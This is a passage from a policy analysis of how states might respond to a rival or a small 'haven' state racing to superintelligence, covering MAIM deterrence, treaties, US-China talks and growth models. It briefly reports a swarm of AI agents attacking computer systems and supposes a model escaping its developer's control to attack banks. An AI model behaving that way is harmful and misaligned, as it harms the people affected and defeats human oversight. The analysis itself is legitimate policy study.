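Detection is probably the most serious difficulty. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a country might approach superintelligence by enlarging its data centres and training runs so gradually that its rival never saw a clear moment to act. Recursive self-improvement is the obvious candidate for a red line, but developers already use AI to help build better AI, and nobody has agreed how much of this would cross the line.

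Defenders of MAIM reply that a vague threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do for NATO to shoot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would. A state could also begin with minor sabotage to show its rival where the limits are. But both sides can see a jet and roughly where the border is, while a government watching a rival's AI programme might miss the change that matters. Delaney expects AI to advance over months or years in a way that spies could follow, though he accepts that an algorithmic breakthrough could take China by surprise.

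Covert attacks are also hard to attribute. Computers fail for ordinary reasons, so a developer might blame a bug or a faulty part. Deniability makes sabotage safer for the attacker, but a victim that doesn't know about the attack learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate. The argument that small attacks serve as a warning holds only if the victim knows who carried them out. In the Perry World House collection, Mueller notes that covert action also makes it harder for the victim to deter attacks, because a government can't threaten to punish an attacker it can't identify. It might also punish the wrong one. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since Russia cannot otherwise compete.

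If the victim does know, it may retaliate. Data centres that train AI may also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so an attack meant as a limited warning could look like the start of a war. Fear of escalation has so far kept nuclear powers out of major direct conflicts with each other, and it might also keep them from carrying out MAIM's threats. Delaney replies that a government will take great risks if it thinks its survival is at stake, and that ideas about acceptable strategy can change quickly, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. He also expects that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would be willing to slow its own programme in return, which would make it easier for Washington to stop.

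Physical strikes are supposed to be the last resort, but better defences against milder attacks could make escalation more likely. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI developers became very good at resisting sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

The leading country could also move its computing underground or spread training over many sites. Delaney counters that computing is still very concentrated, and that dispersing it would take money and enough time that the rival might catch up. Sabotage might also work without stopping the training, because the leading country might hesitate to trust its model with weapons if it suspected tampering. Delaney's reply is fairly strong for now, but it depends on how developers build data centres, which they can change.

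According to Delaney, a government that wants MAIM to work should put its data centres far from cities and military bases, and should not protect them so well that rivals can't see inside or interfere. Burdette and Demelash would instead protect them well, because rivals are less tempted to launch an attack that is likely to fail. If a data centre is left open to sabotage, an intruder may also be able to steal the model. And if only one country leaves its data centres exposed, it lets rivals stop its programme without gaining the ability to stop theirs.

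A haven would usually be unable to take part in such a standoff, because a small state could not credibly threaten to sabotage American or Chinese AI in return.

### Force against states outside a treaty

Under other proposals, countries would first agree to limit AI and then use force against any country that undermines the agreement, including those that never signed it. If Shulman is right about havens, a treaty that leaves out even one permissive country may achieve very little.

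Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, published the best-known version of this proposal in *Time* magazine in 2023. He called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, even in a country that had not agreed to the halt. He thinks that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. He and Nate Soares express the same belief in their 2025 book, according to Clark, who says he is more optimistic than they are. If Yudkowsky is right, an air strike would protect everyone, including the people of the country being bombed, but if he is wrong, a coalition of powerful states would be attacking a smaller one for permitting a profitable industry.

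The legal basis would be weak. A treaty normally binds only the states that join it. The United Nations Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The Council could authorise a strike if none of its five permanent members vetoed it, so the haven's safety might depend on whether one of them would protect it.

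A treaty could still remove some of the problems with MAIM by setting a definite limit, such as a maximum number of chips in one place, so that countries outside the treaty would know in advance what might provoke an attack. If inspectors could check the number, this would resemble Debs and Monteiro's case of a visible investment, in which the threat alone is enough to deter it. The members would have to keep lowering the limit as developers learned to do more with fewer chips, and each reduction would give outsiders a new reason to object.

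Enforcement would also be very uneven. A large coalition could attack a weak haven with few losses, so its threat to do so would be believable. The same threat against a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would be much less believable, for the reasons in Powell's model. But the coalition could usually stop a weak haven by withholding chips, so force would add most against a haven that had already stockpiled them or found another supplier.

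## Accepting the shift and negotiating limits

A government can also leave another country's AI programme alone, prepare to live alongside a stronger country, and try to negotiate limits that bind them both. Supporters of this approach argue that attacks and embargoes are sure to do harm, while the gain they are meant to prevent is only a forecast. Exporters lose customers as soon as an embargo begins, and bombing a data centre could start a war, even if the AI programme would have changed very little.

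### How large the gain is and how long it lasts

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes early AGI leads that bring temporary gains from those that reinforce themselves and become lasting dominance. At first, a government may be unable to tell which kind it faces.

Armed forces often take years to make use of a new technology. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures for the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (2026), and several saw adoption as the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

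In one scenario from the same paper, AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace, and the newest American missile submarines, built to serve for decades, might no longer be able to hide. A country that spent those ten years checking whether its rival's gain was real could lose its safest nuclear weapons. The scenario is invented, and Pruet and colleagues report that nobody they interviewed felt able to predict how AI would affect international security.

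Governments can also harm themselves by panicking. In the RAND crisis exercises run by Predd and colleagues, the aggressive response that some participants wanted would have meant bypassing the US government's usual procedures. Those procedures are slow partly because they give officials a chance to notice that they have misread the evidence.

Accidents are another reason for caution. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) uses scenarios in which AI accidents do different amounts of damage to argue that a modest advantage in resilience could become decisive. On this view, a country that deploys AI more slowly but keeps its power grid and banks running could end up ahead of one that rushes.

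### The AGI Rideout strategy

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. During the Cold War, both superpowers put missiles in hardened silos and submarines, so neither could expect to win by striking first, and neither had to rush to act in a crisis. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on that experience to suggest how the United States could get through the arrival of AGI.

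They would make the American AI ecosystem more resilient, probably by protecting data centres, their power supplies and the models stored in them. They would also develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. If an attack on American AI would achieve little and the United States could soon counter new weapons, a rival has less reason to start a war, even if it reaches AGI first.

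Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out AI race is dangerous in itself, because it rests on the belief that the first country to get AGI will keep an overwhelming advantage. They also want to avoid disrupting American technological progress, so they do not offer Rideout as a way to win the race or to restrict the pace of AI. Its preparations would be useful whether AGI came soon or late, and whichever country built it, so the government would not have to bet on one forecast.

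Rideout depends on defences keeping up with weapons that AI helps to design. A country whose AI is a year behind may find that its defences are a year behind too, so the plan suits the United States better than it suits Brazil or Poland. It would also do little for a country whose main fear is economic dependence.

### Promises not to attack

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, the opposite of MAIM's threat of sabotage. He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, and treats the pledges as a base for further steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons. The leading country would also limit its use of its new abilities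 so that others did not conclude it meant to subjugate them.

He wants much better intelligence on foreign AI programmes, since a government that can see steady progress is less likely to imagine a sudden breakthrough. The United States would keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, but most of the effort would go into resilience across society, including cybersecurity, disaster recovery and practice at running essential services when computers fail. It would also keep the means to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to escape punishment.

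Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Even a brilliant discovery takes time to test and manufacture, so no country could take control of everything in a single moment. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual and think that spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. He expects the more immediate danger to be a series of separate attacks and accidents. The incident Amodei described, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems, fits that forecast.

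Amodei also says AI has begun to speed up its own development, which makes it less safe to assume gradual progress. Effects that depend on factories or clinical trials would still be slowed, but cyberattacks don't require either. Following Mazarr's advice to stay even could also set off the self-fulfilling race that Mateusz warns about, because China cannot easily tell whether heavy American investment is meant to keep pace or to win.

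### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Limits on AI itself require an agreement with a rival, unlike Rideout and most of Mazarr's plan. Shulman thinks states that are unsure who will win should prefer reaching an agreement early to scrambling for one later. In the scenario 80,000 Hours describes, the loser could face rivals whose economies grow to ten, a hundred and then a thousand times the size of its own, and no state can be confident of avoiding that.

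An invented example shows why two blocs are more likely to agree to share power before one has a large lead. Suppose dominating the world is worth 100 to each bloc, being dominated is worth 0, and sharing power is worth 70 to each. A bloc whose chance of winning is p can expect 100p from a race, so it prefers to share as long as p is below 0.7. At even odds, both blocs expect 50 from racing, so both would agree to share. Once one of them has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 90 from racing and would refuse.

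The blocs could still agree to an unequal split. Sharing power is worth 140 in total, so the leader might get 92 and the follower 48, and both would do better than by racing. But the follower would depend on the leader to keep honoring the split after the balance of power had shifted, which is Fearon's problem of promises that nobody can enforce.

Overconfidence could prevent even an early agreement. If each bloc believes it has a 75% chance of winning, both refuse an equal split, although at least one must be wrong. Mazarr reports that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. Fear of accidents makes agreement more likely. If a race has a 20% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing, a bloc would accept an equal split as long as its chance of winning, if no disaster happened, was below 87.5%.

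An agreement also needs machinery that takes years to build, which is why Shulman wants it in place beforehand:

- **Chip tracking.** Governments would record each advanced chip when it leaves the factory and check later that it is where its owner says it is. Starting with new chips is easiest, because so few companies make them. If the world's computing power doubled every year, the chips sold before tracking began would make up half of it after one year and an eighth after three.
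- **Verification.** Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. They might compare a data centre's records with its electricity use, or ask a developer to repeat part of a training run. They would have to do this without learning how to copy the model.
- **Enforcement.** The members would settle in advance what happens to a country that breaks the rules. Otherwise they would begin arguing about the penalty just as the offender was pulling ahead.

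If governments wait to negotiate limits until full recursive self-improvement is a few months away, chips will be untracked and there will be no inspectors they all trust, so any agreement would depend mostly on promises.

### Why arms control fits AI badly

Nuclear arms agreements are relatively easy to verify because nuclear weapons need conspicuous facilities and have few other uses. Inspectors can count missile silos without learning much about the rest of a country's economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Perry World House collection, argue that AI lacks both advantages. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, and both are deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would therefore expose commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of traits an arms control "dead zone".

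Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI as a whole. In their proposal, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set common standards for military systems. These might require distinct hardware, particular safety protocols or watermarks that others could verify. Companies would have reason to join, because governments might pay more for approved systems and shut other suppliers out of profitable markets. Miles Brundage, another contributor, also calls for basic standards, ways to verify them and incentives to comply.

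The cartel would help most with the fear of a hidden military build-up. But a watermark identifies military models only if the military applies it, and a state planning a surprise attack would have good reason to leave it off. Distinct hardware is harder to fake, provided the military model cannot run just as well on ordinary chips. The cartel would do little about a country that becomes powerful through civilian growth, or a company that loses control of a commercial model. Limits on computing power could address both dangers, but they would need the intrusive inspections that Vaynman and Volpe consider so difficult.

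### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By early December 2026, official talks between the United States and China had produced a dialogue, a planned emergency channel and a principle about military AI, but no limits on chips, training or model abilities.

In May, President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks on AI, the first under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the preparations. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that he met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, where officials discussed a channel for AI concerns. The United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident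 channel* (2026).

The two governments formally agreed to the dialogue and the channel during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, which said the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the talks an "AI Dialogue".

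A more practical gap is that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what notice each side owes the other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. If an American model escaped its developer's control and began attacking Chinese banks, a quick call could stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But the call would also reveal a weakness, so officials might delay it if they had no agreed duty to report.

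Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has set a limit on the talks, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. Two governments could still agree to inspect each other, but a treaty that binds other countries looks far off.

Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States restricted China's access to rented chips. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the commitment once as humans taking part in "any" military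 decision made by AI, and once as AI not acting alone in "major" military actions. The second version would not rule out autonomous drones in a small clash.

China's official account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's proposal that the two countries coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention an agreement on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

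The promise has a precedent in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such promises are easy to make because generals usually want to keep control of their own weapons, but compliance is very hard to verify. An inspector who finds a human in the command chain cannot tell whether that person weighs the AI's advice or approves everything it suggests.

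Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips remains open. Bessent said the human-control agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American developers still needed to keep their lead. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A small state outside the agreement

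Even if the United States and China agreed to hold back an industrial explosion, they would still face the problem of Shulman's haven, a state like the UAE that refuses to join. They could offer it a share of the benefits, restrict its access to chips or threaten it. These options are inferred from Shulman's hypothetical, and nobody has tested them.

An offer alone could be far too expensive. The UAE produces roughly half a trillion dollars a year, so the hundredfold increase Shulman imagines would raise its output to about $50 trillion, more than the United States produces now. Two powers that were holding back their own growth could not pay the UAE enough to give up that increase.

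Restricting chips makes the offer affordable by reducing what the haven could gain alone. If the restrictions meant it could only double its output, the members could match the gain with about $500 billion a year, or around 1% of the combined output of the United States and China. They could pay partly in AI services, or in data centres in the haven that inspectors could visit. The haven would be giving up an opportunity in return for future payments, so it would want assets it could keep if the members changed their minds.

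The United States and China would both have to restrict chip sales to the haven. If China joined the agreement but its companies kept selling abroad, the haven could buy Chinese chips instead. The United States would also have to deny chips to a partner that it exempted from many chip licence requirements as recently as July 2026. Members could also refuse to buy the haven's exports, but some members would be tempted to cheat if the haven's robots made goods at a tenth of the usual price.

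Threats cost less and don't require control over chip supplies, but they give the haven a reason to hide its programme or look for a protector. A threat of sanctions would be more credible than a threat of air strikes, and sanctions would be easier to reverse if the members had misjudged the programme. The members could reserve sanctions for a haven that had rejected a fair offer, which would make it harder for the haven to present itself as a victim.

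An offer may lead other countries to threaten to leave unless they get paid too. The members could discourage this by giving every country the same terms from the start, with no bonus for holding out. That would cost more at first, but most countries have too little electricity, money or expertise to become havens, so they would probably accept much less than the UAE would. The members would still need to settle the terms before a haven had enough chips and robots to make more of its own, because after that, restricting its supplies would no longer reduce what it could gain by refusing.

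## Could a small state surge ahead and stay ahead?

Every response to a haven has drawbacks, so how strongly a government should respond depends on what the haven could achieve if left alone. Larger countries could mostly ignore a small state that could never grow beyond a modest fraction of a great power's size, but they would have good reason to act early if it could overtake them within a few years and keep its lead. Nobody has seen an economy run by AI and robots, so estimates of what a haven could achieve rely on arithmetic, growth models and a few measurements of today's factories.

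### How fast robots could build robots

Forethought's research note divides the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. People in manual jobs wear cameras and microphones, and an AI that can see the whole site advises each of them and reorganises the work around them. Forethought guesses that physical output could rise about tenfold. Output would double as average workers got closer to the best ones, triple as firms became better run, and double again as people who had lost office jobs moved into manual work.

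A haven could move through this stage quickly because the stage requires no new kind of machine. The main limits are how fast people adapt and what regulators allow, and constant monitoring of workers would face bitter opposition in many countries. But a larger state could copy the method just as quickly once it decided to.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A group of factories could make every part of the machines inside them, including more robots, though no single robot would copy itself. Forethought used two rough methods to estimate roughly one doubling a year with today's physical technology.

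One method starts with existing factories. American manufacturers produce about half as much value each year as their buildings and machines are worth, so factories that made only more factories would take about two years to double. Forethought thinks much better management by AI could cut this to a year or less. The other method starts with a hypothetical humanoid robot that costs $100,000, works day and night, and does as much as six American labourers who each earn $40,000 a year. It would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would also need new factories, which are expensive to build quickly, and this raises the estimate to between one and two years. Savings on engineers and managers bring it back to about one year. Neither method allows for shortages of electricity or minerals. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

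Growth would speed up as factories gained experience and robots became cheaper to make. Judging by other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything. Forethought takes its upper limit on the speed of growth from biology, where fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. How fast animals breed is weak evidence about how fast factories can grow, so the yearly estimate deserves much more weight than the later ones.

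### Six doublings

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) produced an estimated $569 billion in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE enters new cycle as trade, tech drive post-oil expansion* (2026). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) projects that the United States will produce about $31.8 trillion in 2026, according to Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026*. The Emirati economy is therefore about 1/55 the size of the American one, or about 1/51 using the IMF's higher 2026 figure for the UAE of $622 billion, reported in Al Bayan's *صندوق النقد* (2026). With either figure, the UAE's economy would have to double nearly six times to match the American one.

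Suppose the haven starts doubling every T years while the large state stands still. After a delay of D years, the large state changes its rules and grows at the same pace. From then on the haven's size, as a fraction of the large state's, stays at

2^(D/T) / 55.

| Doubling time | Haven's relative size after a two-year delay | Delay needed for the haven to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 4% | 11.6 years |
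| One year | 7% | 5.8 years |
| Six months | 29% | 2.9 years |
| Three months | 4.7 times as large | 1.4 years |

If the haven doubled in size every year, a large state could spend two years noticing the problem, arguing about it and passing laws, and still be nearly fourteen times the haven's size. If the haven doubled every three months, the large state would be far behind after the same two years. The case for acting at once therefore depends heavily on how fast the haven would grow, which nobody can measure yet.

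The haven could raise its output early by using AI to direct human workers. A tenfold rise is about 3.3 doublings, more than half the number needed to match the large state, and would bring the haven to 18% of the large state's output before it built any robot factories. The real gain would be smaller because Forethought's tenfold figure covers only physical production, and much of any modern economy is services.

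A haven could also become dangerous well before its economy matched that of the United States. Three doublings would make the UAE's economy about as large as Japan's is today, with far fewer people. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, since economies have recently taken about 30 years to double. They think such a lead could be enough for military dominance. A haven whose total economy was still much smaller than that of the United States could be far ahead per person, with newer machines and perhaps newer weapons.

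### How long the large state would wait

A formula designed for a different problem gives a rough idea of the delay. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), written for a philanthropic funder, estimates how far poor countries would fall behind in automation. Its model assumes that businesses automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. If the cost of machines halves every three years, a country where machines are ten times as expensive relative to workers will automate the same task about ten years later.

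The same reasoning can apply to regulation. If the large state's rules make a robot factory four times as expensive as in the haven, the state will be six years late, just long enough for a haven that doubles every year to catch up. If the rules only double the cost, the delay is three years. But a government can repeal expensive rules far more easily than a poor country can stop being poor. Construction would still take time after a repeal. RAND uses a range of 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres and 2.5 to 6.5 for chip factories, though the haven would need this time too.

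The UAE is a less obvious candidate than Shulman's example suggests, because much of its workforce consists of low-paid migrants and replacing a worker saves less money where wages are low. An American warehouse or construction company would have more reason to buy the first robots, if the law let it use them.

A fixed delay also matters more once growth accelerates. Coefficient Giving compares this to a bicycle race, where a 30-second lead is a much longer distance when the riders go downhill. Suppose each country's first three doublings take a year each, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. A haven with a two-year head start is 7% of the large state's size after three years and 21% after four and a half years, and it overtakes the large state less than a year later.

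By then the haven would be producing more than three times as much as the whole world does today, on a territory smaller than Portugal. It would probably run short of land, power or materials long before that. The example also assumes that each country learns only from its own factories. If the large state could copy what the haven had learned and start at the haven's current speed, the haven would stay at 7%.

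### Why a closed economy favours the larger country

Davidson considers the great powers' version of the question in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When countries all grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. But if AI lets a country turn its output into more workers, and those workers produce more output, the growth rate itself may keep rising. Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation,

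Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t),

where Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time, and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a country that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose the large state starts growing at an annual rate of 50%. It doubles in the first year, again in the next six months and again in the three months after that. The equation then gives infinite output at the end of the second year, which is impossible, so at most it describes the period before physical limits slow growth. A haven 1/55 the size and closed to trade starts growing at 0.9% a year and takes 55 years to double for the first time. It would need a head start of more than a century to keep its lead.

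Davidson's equation probably exaggerates the advantage of size, since Singapore's smaller size has not made it grow more slowly than India. But Singapore trades with everyone and can use technology that others have developed, while the equation applies to economies that do neither. A small state can lead only by importing capital, chips, machines and ideas from other countries.

A large investment fund might not be enough either. Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the world if it acquired $1 trillion of factories and machines and had nine months before others matched its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, so the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake it in that time. A haven that let such a company build on its land would need the same growth rate. Davidson would bet against monthly doublings soon after AGI arrives,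 but he has since come to think they are more plausible once AI has rapidly improved its own software.

### What a haven would have to import

Advanced chips are the hardest input to replace. They depend on TSMC's factories, ASML's machines, and fast memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Davidson argues that even the United States would struggle without foreign suppliers, because American engineers would have to rediscover everything ASML has learned before they could make more of the best chips.

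Robots and power plants also have supply bottlenecks. Two Japanese companies, Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco, are leading makers of the precision gears in robot joints. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries build most of the world's large gas turbines. China is the main alternative for much of this equipment, and it dominates the production of solar panels, batteries and rare-earth magnets. The United States and its allies could therefore deny a haven the best chips without China's help, but they would need that help to deny it machines in general.

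Suppliers can also raise their prices instead of refusing to sell. If a haven badly needs ASML's machines and several other customers want them too, ASML can demand a large part of the profit. In the comments on his post, Davidson argued that a leading AI company would have the same problem, because firms like ASML could wait a few months and deal with a competitor.

Foreign ownership would also make the haven's lead less secure. Companies would build robot factories there because other countries forbade them to build at home. Once a larger country lifted its ban, those companies could ship robots to it and start building with what they had learned. The larger country would then begin with the haven's latest technology and some of its machines, so the delay would do less damage than the simple formula suggests.

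### Half of the world's output

Davidson considers four objections to his argument, the first of which concerns trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it tried to grow on its own, the other three-quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson suggests that the leading AI country might reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A similar rise would take the United States to about 70%, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

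An eightfold rise in output would take the UAE from about 0.5% of the world total to 4%. Even if every other economy stopped growing, the UAE would need between seven and eight doublings to produce more than half of world output.

Davidson's next objection is that no country is self-sufficient. He imagines that suddenly ending trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output could accept this, because it would still be on course to outgrow the others and might recover within months if its economy was doubling very quickly. It could also use the threat to get a better trade deal, or separate itself gradually. A haven's trading partners could use the same threat against it, since they would lose only one customer while the haven would lose nearly all its supplies.

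Davidson also worries that a coalition that surges ahead could itself split. If 51 of 100 equal players join up and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the other 25. Players who foresee this may prefer not to start. Davidson thinks a single country can avoid the problem because its government can stop parts of the country from breaking away, and that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together. A haven's backers would have less to unite them, since they would mostly be foreign investors and companies, each free to take a better offer.

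The objection Davidson finds fairly convincing is that technologies spread, because copying them is easier than inventing them. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technologies. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

Business would spread the technology even without spies. Davidson expects American AI companies to make a lot of money by telling workers in German factories how to build better robots, which would leave Germany with the robots. Blocking such sales would make the United States poorer in the short run but increase its share of future output, and the US government would have to overrule its own companies to do it. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort. He can imagine it coming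 from an American-led bloc determined to exclude authoritarian countries, or from a small group that had seized power.

A government that controls its country's biggest companies might find such coordination easier. The Forethought podcast discusses whether authoritarian states have a structural advantage in the industrial explosion, and could win the race to industrial dominance even if they lose the race to AGI. The UAE is a monarchy with large state-owned investors, so this possibility partly applies to it. But it would have great trouble keeping secrets from the foreign companies that originally owned those secrets.

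### Copying at human speed

In the comments on Davidson's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, disagreed with him about diffusion. Kokotajlo argued that people leak, spy and take apart rivals' products at human speed, so if AI made one country's progress a hundred times faster, foreign engineers would not copy its products that much faster. Copying a product might still take them months or years, and it would be obsolete by the time they finished. Spying would also get harder, because AI systems would do the research and hardly any people would know the secrets.

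Kokotajlo applied this to small states. He thinks one could outgrow the rest of the world if it was years ahead, or perhaps only months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. In his example, Israel has a six-month lead in AI far beyond human abilities. It could sell software, medicines and advice to the world, then spend the money on minerals and robot factories. But he acknowledged that if Israel had 5% of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, the Americans would probably catch up fast, so he had to assume the lead to continue the scenario.

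Davidson replied that the followers would also have powerful AI and could use it to copy the leader. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months behind might be far too slow. Davidson accepted that this could be true if AI improved its own software as explosively as in *AI 2027*. But he thinks those software gains must eventually run out, after which the followers would get AI about as good as the leader's and might still have years to catch up in industry. Kokotajlo expects the industrial explosion to be under way by then, and fast enough that the leader already has more than half of the world's useful factories and machines.

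The best open-weight models lag the frontier by four months. That is short at today's pace, but if AI research ran a hundred times faster, the same lag would equal more than 30 years of progress at today's rate. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strongest for a country with its own frontier developer. A haven with only factories and foreign data centres would be a follower in AI, and could lose access to the best models when they mattered most.

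### When growth slows down

A state that outgrows everyone else may not stay ahead. If its rapid growth ends because it runs out of things to automate or places to build, countries behind it on the same path keep growing quickly for a while and the gap shrinks. With a two-year head start, the leader's output is 256 times a follower's when output doubles every three months, but only about 6% larger when output grows by 3% a year.

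In the long run, land and energy could matter more than a head start. The United States has more than a hundred times the UAE's area, so a lead the UAE gained on its own territory would probably be temporary. According to Forethought's essay, a country could make such a lead permanent by claiming resources nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that controlled the rest would have an enormous advantage even after technology stopped improving.

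Davidson leaves open whether a country could claim a share of space much larger than its share of the world economy, since other countries would see the stakes and compete. A haven would first have to gain a dominant share of the world economy, or else reach space so far ahead of everyone that its size no longer mattered.

### RAND's simulations

The RAND study of decisive economic advantage, by the economist Tobias Sytsma, uses a formal model to ask when an early lead in AGI lasts. It has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can do any work a person can. The model follows the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (x), how widely their economies use it (z) and how much hardware they have to run it on (h). Together with ordinary capital, these determine the gap in income (y). After the initial head start fades, the gaps change as follows:

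- change in x = λx·x + β·z
- change in z = λz·z + ρ·x
- change in h = λh·h + μ·y

All the gaps are logarithms. If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, z grows more slowly in the model and learning depends on h. A negative λ means a gap tends to close. For example, a λx of −0.14 would halve a lead in AI quality in about five years if nothing else happened. A positive λx means better AI helps its owner improve it faster than others can copy it, which is recursive self-improvement. β is learning from use, ρ is the tendency to use better AI more widely, and μ is the spending of extra income on hardware.

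A lead can grow without recursive self-improvement. If λx and λz are both negative and hardware is plentiful, the gaps widen when

βρ > λxλz.

If both λs are −0.2, the right side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the leader pulls away, because using AI improves it faster than copying and imitation can close the gap.

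Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing most of them at random from wide ranges.

| Assumption | Range |
|---|---|
| Self-reinforcement of a lead in AI quality (λx) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| Closing of the gap in use (λz) | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| Learning from use (β) and wider use of better AI (ρ) | 0 to 1 each |
| Hardware spending from extra income (μ) | 0.003 to 0.1 |
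| Productivity of AI compared with a human worker | 1 to 16 times |
| Length of the initial head start | 3, 6, 12 or 24 months |

In about a fifth of the runs, the follower caught up or was on course to do so. In about half, the leader's income became a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap kept widening but was still small at the end, with the leader about 30% richer on average. A longer head start made hundredfold leads more common but hardly changed how often the gap widened.

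These shares depend heavily on the range chosen for λx. It is positive, meaning that AI recursively improves itself, in about five-eighths of the runs, and in this model a positive λx is enough to make a lead grow. Nearly four in five of those runs ended in a hundredfold lead, against about one in twenty of the rest, and they produced about 96% of all hundredfold leads. The finding that half of all leads become hundredfold therefore mostly reflects how often the simulation assumed self-improving AI. Sytsma says the results are not forecasts.

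He also tested what the follower could do after the leader had become five times as rich. One policy package restricted the leader's chips, slowed its hardware growth and weakened its learning. At medium strength, it prevented a hundredfold lead in 68% of cases without recursive self-improvement but only 6% of cases with it. A milder attempt to keep the leader's AI out of other markets prevented such a lead in 15% of cases without self-improvement and less than 1% with it. Acting earlier generally helped more than acting more forcefully, especially against self-improving AI. If recursive self-improvement works as the model assumes, a government that waits for clear evidence of a runaway lead may be too late to stop it.

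The RAND model fits the United States and China better than it fits a haven, because its benchmark assumes the blocs start out equal. If the UAE's output grew by a factor a hundred times larger than America's, its economy would still end up less than twice the size of America's. The model also leaves out the possibility that foreign companies refuse to sell chips to the leader. A small state would have less money to spend on hardware and would have to buy nearly all of it from abroad, so the loop in which income buys hardware and hardware generates income would be easier to break.

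### A threshold or a slope

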